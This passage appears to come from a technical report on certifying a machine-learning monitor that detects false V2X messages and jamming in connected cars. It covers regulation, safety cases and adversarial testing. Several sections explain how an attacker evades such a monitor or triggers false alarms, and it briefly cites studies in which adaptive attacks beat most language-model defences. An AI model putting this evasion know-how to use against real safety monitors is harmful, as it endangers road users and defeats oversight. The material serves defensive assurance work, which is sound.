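Future vehicle rules would cover the monitor only if it counts as a safety component. The amended definition includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure would endanger people. The example monitor qualifies on both grounds if the car relies on it to keep a safe distance. A model that only helps the manufacturer compile statistics about jamming probably doesn't qualify.

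Different rules could apply to the same model outside the car. The Act separately lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, and ERTICO says the high-risk requirements for such systems begin on 2 December 2027. A road authority that used the monitor to protect traffic at junctions might therefore have to meet Article 15 directly, before any carmaker does.

A V2X unit sold separately as radio equipment might come under Section A. The amendment makes this less likely because it excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons that don't affect health and safety, such as spectrum use.

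The new article on testing could help developers collect better evidence. It lets EU countries permit road tests, under a plan agreed with the authorities, to check high-risk AI in vehicles against the Act's requirements. A test with a real jammer would also need the radio regulator's permission, since jamming is otherwise illegal.

### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China applies R155. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without an authority's prior approval. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring V2X radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. The example monitor therefore has no federal vehicle safety standard for V2X to meet.

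NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance advises manufacturers to consider manipulated sensor signals, including satellite spoofing and excessive false positives from machine learning. It addresses induced false alarms more directly than anything in R155's annex, but it sets no test or limit. NHTSA can also order a recall if a vulnerability amounts to a safety defect, so a carmaker could face legal consequences after an attack on a monitor even if no rule required it to test that monitor.

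China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to previously approved types from January 2028. Like R155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment, but it adds technical requirements and test methods. Vehicles must check V2X certificates and be able to recognise malicious V2X data and denial-of-service attacks on their communication channels.

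This is the most explicit requirement to detect false V2X data in the rules covered here. The denial-of-service requirement concerns how the vehicle handles attack packets, which suggests it is meant for floods of data rather than radio noise. A fixed rule could satisfy both requirements, and the standard sets no detection rate for judging whether a learned monitor is better.

### When an attack exploits a weakness in the model

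Separating safety from security works well when accidents and attacks have different causes. A learned monitor can fail in the same way by accident or under attack, but an attacker makes the failure far more likely.

Suppose the example car's safety team discovers that the monitor misses one unusual pattern of interference. Ordinary equipment produces the pattern about once in every 10 million km of driving, or about once in 800 years for someone who drives 12,000 km a year, so the team accepts it as a rare limitation under ISO 21448. The security team has listed the monitor as its defence against jamming and lowered the risk rating because the monitor detected 95% of recorded attacks. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can transmit it on every journey, and the monitor will miss it almost every time.

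A thorough threat analysis should include attacks on the monitor itself, and ISO/SAE 21434 gives the security team good reason to look for them. But finding a model's weak points takes different skills from finding an unprotected port or a stolen key. The safety engineers are the most likely to know about this pattern, but they have already classified it as rare.

Similarly, the two teams can overlook false alarms caused by an attacker. The security team may treat widening the gap to the car ahead or ignoring a sender as a safe response to suspicion. The safety team may check how often the monitor triggers these responses in normal traffic, but not how often an attacker could trigger them. If the response is hard braking, an attacker can create a hazard by triggering it.

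ISO 26262 requires organisations to set up communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams, and R155 lists effects on safe operation among the possible consequences of an attack. Neither document specifies what the teams should tell each other about a learned model. The safety team would need to pass on every input the monitor is known to misjudge, however rare in normal driving. The cybersecurity team would need to provide evasion and false-alarm rates for each type of attack, because an average can hide the worst one, as it did with sweeping jamming in CITADEL's tests on factory Wi-Fi.

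## Can test results support a safety case?

No standard sets a pass mark for a learned monitor, so a carmaker has to make its own safety case that the monitor is good enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A monitor that is acceptable as a source of warnings might therefore be unacceptable in a car that follows another at 5 metres.

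### A small safety case

Take the example car again. While cooperative adaptive cruise control is on, its monitor checks the messages from the car ahead, and an alarm makes the car widen its gap and rely on radar. The safety case could start from this top claim:

*On motorways, the monitor flags dangerous false messages early enough for the car to fall back safely, and it seldom makes the car fall back without cause.*

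"Early enough" and "seldom" need numbers. At a gap of 5 metres, a follower that can brake at 8 m/s² has about 0.65 seconds to react, so the carmaker might require an alarm within 0.5 seconds. Suppose the carmaker also accepts a monitor that misses 5% of dangerous message sequences and causes one needless fallback per 100 hours. Four sub-claims would then support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
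|---|---|
| Meeting these limits keeps the car safe | A hazard analysis, and simulations in which cars react to false messages |
| The data represent the road and its attackers | Recordings from many regions, and a documented range of attacks |
| The model meets the limits on inputs its developers have never seen | Tests by a separate team, including attacks built to beat this model |
| The monitor still meets the limits in the finished car | Tests on production hardware, records from cars in use, and new tests after every update |

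Ordinary driving can provide good evidence about needless fallbacks. If the car drives for 300 hours in representative traffic without one, the carmaker can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 100 hours. The carmaker can't test the 5% limit on misses in the same way, because a test car would rarely encounter a real attack.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also recommends writing down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The templates' developers held two workshops with defence officials and outside experts to look for defeaters. For this monitor, the most obvious defeater is that an attacker could own a copy of it.

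### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case around one learned component. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists it among the current methods for systems of this kind. The process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a complete case for a system that brakes for pedestrians. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the stages using a camera that recognises stop signs. Comparing this camera with a V2X monitor is useful because the monitor, unlike the camera, has to detect attackers who may try to evade it.

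**Scoping** turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component. Paterson and colleagues start from how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They conclude that the detector must recognise a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. Missing one frame in 20 does little harm, because at 50 km/h a 30-frame-per-second camera would capture about 170 frames of each sign. A V2X monitor also gets many chances to catch a false sender, but an attacker who has found a sequence that the monitor misses can send it every time.

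The next step is to set requirements that developers can measure. The stop-sign detector must reach an average precision of 0.90 and maintain it in rain, fog, glare and poor light. Experts decide which conditions a car is likely to meet. For a V2X monitor, they could list tunnels, dense traffic, lost messages and poor satellite reception, but an attacker would look for a combination that the experts considered too unlikely to include.

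**Data management** requires relevant, accurate, complete and balanced data. In the example, the images came from Germany, so the developers removed signs that don't exist on British roads. They also added artificial images of heavy rain. Developers could prepare honest V2X traffic data in much the same way. Artificial attacks are less convincing than artificial rain, because they cover only what their designers thought of.

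During model learning, developers record their design decisions, train many candidate models and choose one with a good balance between misses and false alarms. Two candidates may get the same test score even though one has learned how cars move and the other has learned where the roads in the simulation are. Developers can't tell from the score which one to choose unless the test data come from other roads.

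**Verification** tests the chosen model on data that its developers have never used. Paterson and colleagues ask testers to collect difficult cases with an adversarial mindset, such as partly hidden signs in fog. Such cases would also reveal many ordinary weaknesses in a monitor. Unlike fog, an attack can be tailored to the model, because an attacker can calculate an input from the model's weights. The carmaker itself has to add such attacks to the verification tests.

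**Deployment** covers tests on the real hardware and continued checks in use. Paterson and colleagues want the system to compare its performance with the requirements while it runs, and to switch to an alternative if it falls short. A car can count its alarms and detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can't tell how many attacks it missed.

AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning, so a carmaker would have to adapt it for an anomaly detector trained only on honest traffic. It is still a good framework for this monitor, mainly because it requires the carmaker to state what each test result is meant to prove. The serious gaps are in the evidence about attackers.

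### Why an average miss rate says little about an attacker

Suppose a monitor catches all of 3,000 dangerous sequences drawn at random from a large collection. If future sequences come from the same collection with the same probabilities, it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. An attacker has no reason to respect those probabilities. The two quantities to compare are

average miss rate = Σ p(x)·m(x)

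worst case = max m(x)

where p(x) is the probability that sequence x appears in the test, and m(x) is 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if not. A test estimates the average. An attacker chooses x, and if the average is above zero, at least one sequence has m(x) = 1. A monitor that misses 5% of test attacks could therefore miss every attack on the road.

Finding a suitable sequence may not take long. If 5% of variants evade the monitor, an attacker who tries them at random has a 90% chance of finding one within 45 attempts. If only one in 10,000 does, the search takes 10,000 attempts on average, which an attacker with a copy of the monitor can run on a computer in 100 seconds if each takes a hundredth of a second. The sequence must also be dangerous and possible to transmit, which makes the search harder, but methods that use the model's gradient need far fewer attempts than random guessing.

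Qayyum, Usama and colleagues warned early on, in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), that learned systems assume training and test data have the same statistical distribution, and that adversaries can exploit differences between the two.

### Do two monitors protect twice?

A second monitor seems an easy way to reduce misses. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

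If two monitors, A and B, each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both. If every attack that defeats A also defeats B, the figure is 0.05 × 1 = 5%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between their misses lets about 1.2% of attacks past both, nearly five times the figure for independent monitors.

At most 5% of attacks will get past both monitors, but only while each monitor's miss rate stays at 5%. If an attacker raises both rates to 60%, between 20% and 60% of attacks will get past both.

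Two neural networks trained on the same simulated streets probably make many of the same mistakes, and VehiGAN's models share both their training data and their inputs. Training models to differ may not be enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke a defence for image classifiers that relied on this kind of diversity.

A check that uses different physical evidence is more promising. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) recommends roadside sensors as an independent way to verify how vehicles behave. An attacker needs believable messages and a real vehicle in the right place to fool both a message monitor and a roadside camera. But checks that use different sensors can still depend on the same input. If a car uses its satellite position both to check messages and to compare them with radar, one satellite spoofer can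 disrupt both checks.

Carmakers should therefore measure how often both monitors miss the same attack instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.25%, they would need about 1,200 unrelated test attacks with no joint misses. Some of those attacks should target both monitors at once. CITADEL's three anomaly signals, for instance, were only weakly correlated on Wi-Fi data recorded in a laboratory without vehicles, but one perturbation might still suppress two of them. Research on language models faces the same difficulty, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures combined safeguards using an adversary that knows which defence it faces.

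### Five false alarms a second

A monitor that checks every neighbour produces false alarms much faster than its percentage suggests. With 50 neighbours sending ten messages a second and a 1% false positive rate, the car gets

50 × 10 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a second

or 18,000 an hour. To have only one an hour, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one message in 1.8 million.

In the safety case, the monitor checks only the car ahead and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would still give 36 false alarms an hour, or 3,600 in 100 hours. The case allows only one needless fallback in that time, so the car must combine several alarms before it falls back.

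A car could wait for three alarms in a row about the same neighbour before it reacts, but how much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If 50 neighbours each send ten messages a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises five false alarms a second. With independent errors, three in a row would occur about once every 33 minutes. But sequence models usually examine overlapping windows. If each window holds a neighbour's latest 20 messages, one odd message stays in the window for two seconds and can trigger 20 alarms in a row. The five false alarms a second might then come from one incident every four seconds, and almost every incident would pass the three-alarm test.

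Errors can also cluster across neighbours, for example under a bridge or when the receiving car's own position is wrong. A better measure for a safety case is false incidents per hour of driving, where a run of alarms with one cause counts as one incident.

Overlapping windows also make the test data less informative. An hour with 50 neighbours gives 1.8 million windows, but only about 90,000 that don't overlap, and those from one car on one road still resemble each other. Developers who treat all 1.8 million as separate tests will be far too confident in the result.

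### How tests differ from roads

Misleading evaluations are common throughout security research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in each. In 90% of the papers, the data didn't properly represent the real problem. In 73%, the model's developers had used information that wouldn't be available in practice. None of the papers was about V2X, but the same mistakes affect V2X monitors. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still says a week is better spent reading the list than doing further tuning.

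One of Arp and colleagues' experiments, on Android malware, shows how large the effect can be. The harmless apps came from Google's store, while most of the malicious ones in the usual datasets came from Chinese stores. When the researchers took both kinds from Google's store, one detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The web address of Google's store had been one of the detector's most useful clues. A V2X monitor would make a similar mistake if it recognised the streets of a simulation instead of false movement.

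**Simulated traffic** is the most obvious difference. *MistralBSM* notes that the extended VeReMi dataset covers 1.61 km² of Luxembourg, with at most 67.4 vehicles per km². That is about 110 vehicles in total. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* points out that recorded traffic also can't react to the detector's decisions.

Better data exist for honest traffic. The US government publishes real messages in the *Tampa CV Pilot Basic Safety Message (BSM) Sample*, though the pilot-data study found many faulty values in Tampa's messages. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) combines measured movements of more than 100,000 vehicles with simulated European V2X radio. It studies radio performance, but developers could use the same approach to look for false alarms in realistic traffic.

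Attacks also make up a much larger share of messages in the test data than on a road. For a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, 98% of alarms are correct if 30% of messages are false, but less than 1% are correct if only one message in 10,000 is false.

**Related samples** in the training and test data inflate test scores. Suppose developers cut a car's messages into windows of 20, each starting one message after the last, and put a random 70% of the windows in the training set. About 91% of the test windows will have at least one neighbouring window in the training set, so the model will have trained on at least 19 of the 20 messages in each of them.

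Engineers who work on car cameras know the problem of data leakage between training and test sets well. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one engineer describes mixing images from several vehicles and splitting them at random. Participants also recall surprisingly good results in situations for which they had little data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that map-building models performed significantly worse when researchers trained and tested them on different places. V2X developers should likewise separate their training and test data by vehicle, place and time. CITADEL's developers left gaps of 128 windows between their datasets for this reason.

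Perturbations added on a computer are not subject to the timing errors, reflections and noise of radio transmission, which would probably weaken many attacks on a jamming detector. Transmission weakens false messages much less.

The hardest problem for a safety case is testing with fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the detector does. Sedar and Kalalas's September 2026 tests, for example, used five types of fixed false message. Even a test with real traffic can have this limit. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026) describes a study with data from a roundabout in Michigan. The 96% in the title is accuracy, which doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If 4% of the samples were attacks, a monitor that never raised an alarm would also score 96%.

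### Testing with an attacker who adapts

In an adaptive evaluation, testers design their attack to target a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences for learned classifiers, mostly of images, and defeated all of them. Developers had already run adaptive tests on nearly all of these defences, but had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools, but they had to analyse each defence separately and concluded that the process cannot be automated.

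For the example monitor, an adaptive evaluation could work like this:

1. Give the testers the model's weights, its alarm threshold, the plausibility rules and the logic that triggers a fallback. Arp and colleagues recommend tests with full knowledge where possible, because security shouldn't depend on keeping the design secret.
2. Define success as a dangerous reaction by the car without a timely alarm. A lower anomaly score isn't enough.
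3. Restrict the testers to messages that a real sender could transmit.
4. Start with a simple attack, find out why it fails, and change it. Look for one component whose failure would defeat the whole system.
5. Try several search methods, including some that don't use gradients.
6. Repeat the exercise with false alarms as the goal.

Testers should design attacks to minimise the highest score in any window, rather than the average score. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.8 and an attack lasts for seven windows. A sequence that scores 0.9 in one window and 0.4 in the other six has an average of 0.47, but it triggers an alarm. A sequence that scores 0.7 in every window has a higher average but triggers no alarm. Testers who minimise the average might therefore miss attacks that evade the monitor and wrongly conclude that it is robust.

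Random choices in the defence need a similar adjustment. VehiGAN picks some of its models at random for each decision, so testers should follow the average gradient over many picks:

∇E[s(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇sᵢ(x)

Here sᵢ is the anomaly score from the i-th random pick. Repeating this over many small steps would be a much stronger test than the single step Shahriar and colleagues used.

Attack tests can prove that a monitor has a weakness, but not that it has none, because testers with more time or other methods might still find one. In CITADEL's tests, a search without gradients evaded the detector more often than a gradient attack with full knowledge of the model, so a carmaker that had stopped after the gradient attack would have underestimated the evasion rate. The gap can be much larger. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against most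 of twelve defences for which the originally reported rates were near zero.

A safety case can still use the result if it states how much effort the testers made. "Three specialists with full access failed to exceed 5% evasion in six weeks" is useful evidence of how much effort an attack takes, but the carmaker shouldn't use the 5% as a miss rate in a calculation.

### What a robustness certificate proves

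A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, up to a certain size, can alter the model's decision. It therefore covers even attacks within that limit that no tester has thought of.

The calculation is easy for a monitor that multiplies each input by a weight wᵢ and adds the results. If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, the total can move by at most

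ε · Σ|wᵢ|

For the 200-input model used earlier to explain adversarial examples, that limit is 1. No permitted change can therefore hide an attack that scores 1.5 above the alarm threshold, but this calculation doesn't rule out hiding one that scores 0.5 above it.

Neural networks need much more computation, and Paterson and colleagues say that current methods can't handle many of the networks used in industry. V2X monitors may be easier to handle because they can have far fewer inputs. VehiGAN, for example, has 120, compared with about six million for a high-definition video frame.

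The limit ε is a bigger problem than the computing time. A certificate for speed changes of up to 0.2 m/s doesn't cover a sender that gradually raises its reported speed until it is 7 m/s too high, and it doesn't normally cover missing messages. A larger ε would include more attacks, but it would also include honest sequences, and a useful monitor must distinguish the two.

A certificate also doesn't show that the decision is correct. A monitor that never raises an alarm is perfectly robust, because no change can alter its output. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified image classifiers that makes changes larger than the certified limit but hard for a person to notice. The classifier then gives a wrong answer with a valid certificate. A monitor could likewise give a certified wrong answer for a false journey that looks entirely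 normal.

Certificates would be more useful against induced false alarms. For example, developers might be able to prove that no speed error up to 0.2 m/s makes the monitor flag a given honest sequence. They could also certify the monitor against physically meaningful changes. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool that finds how much fog a sign detector can tolerate. A similar tool for V2X could find the largest steady speedometer error an honest car can have before the monitor flags it.

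### Should the monitor count towards the car's safety?

A monitor carries safety credit if the carmaker relies on its detections when calculating collision risk. Suppose the example car would meet one dangerous false sequence in 100,000 hours, and each would cause a collision if nothing stopped it. If the carmaker credits the monitor with 95% recall, the calculated rate falls to one collision in two million hours.

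Supporters of safety credit can argue that engineers rely on imperfect protections all the time, and that refusing to count a useful one has drawbacks. Without credit, the car can't follow at 5 metres, and widening the gaps to 30 metres would cut the capacity of a lane full of platoons by about 70%. For a hazard round a bend, the monitor may be the only check.

The opposing position is that the monitor may only add protection to a car that is already safe without it. Hawkins and colleagues allow something close to this, noting that a backup without machine learning can reduce the burden of proof on the learned component. In the example car, the backup would be a timer, radar and a gap wide enough for radar alone. The carmaker could then test three versions of the monitor: one that never raises an alarm, one that raises it constantly, and one that switches on and off at the worst moments.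 If the car stays acceptably safe with all three, an attacker who fully controls the monitor's output can't make the car unsafe. This claim is much easier to support than a limit on evasion.

A carmaker that calls its monitor an extra, but shortens the gap between vehicles because the monitor is there, has given it safety credit. Even as an extra, a monitor can make the car less safe if it causes hard braking or discards true warnings.

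The case for credit is strongest for accidental errors. Errors from a faulty sensor or a badly placed roadside unit aren't aimed at the monitor's weak points, so a miss rate from representative driving is a fair estimate of future misses. It isn't for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for those weak points. If an attacker finds a sequence that always works, the collision rate in the example goes back to one in 100,000 hours, or higher if the discovery encourages more attacks. On the published evidence, a carmaker with enough road data could justify some credit for accidental errors, but none for attacks.

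### After a model update

Retraining can change every weight in a model, so old test results don't automatically apply to the new version. Two versions with 95% recall may miss different attacks, and in the worst case the old version caught every attack the new one misses. Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment stage to every update for this reason. Even a software-only update can matter. In their example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model with less precise weights, so the developers repeat the verification on that computer.

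False alarms are fairly easy to recheck because honest drivers' messages don't depend on the monitor, so developers can replay the same 300 hours of recordings through every new version. They need fresh recordings from time to time, because repeatedly choosing between versions on the same data tends to select those that scored well by chance. If 20 versions all have a true recall of 95% and make unrelated errors, the highest recall measured on 1,000 test attacks will typically be about 1.3 percentage points too high.

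Stored attacks are less reliable as tests once a monitor has been retrained. Ordinary false messages remain a good test, but an adversarial perturbation is calculated for a particular model. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the attack that did the most harm when the attacker had full knowledge of the model did far less when the attacker knew only its design. A retrained monitor has the same design but new weights, so old perturbations will tend to make it look more robust than it is. Testers therefore have to calculate new ones for each version.

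Repeating the adaptive evaluation after each update limits how often a carmaker can update a monitor that the safety case relies on. If the evaluation takes specialists six weeks, the carmaker can't release weekly updates through federated learning without skipping it. A monitor that only adds protection is easier to update, because the tests with the alarm always on and always off don't depend on the monitor's weights. The carmaker would have to repeat those tests only if it changed how the car responds to the alarm.

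Experience on the road can also show that the original requirements were wrong. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that classified tissue correctly but marked too little of it, a hazard its developers hadn't foreseen. A V2X monitor could have a similar problem if it correctly flagged a false position and the car then ignored every message from the victim of a satellite spoofer. Retraining wouldn't help, because the monitor's recall would already be perfect. The carmaker would have to revisit the hazard analysis and change how the car responds to a flag.

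When somebody publishes a working attack, there may be no time to test a new version of the monitor before responding. The carmaker can remotely switch off close following until the new version passes its tests, leaving the cars to rely on radar and keep wider gaps.
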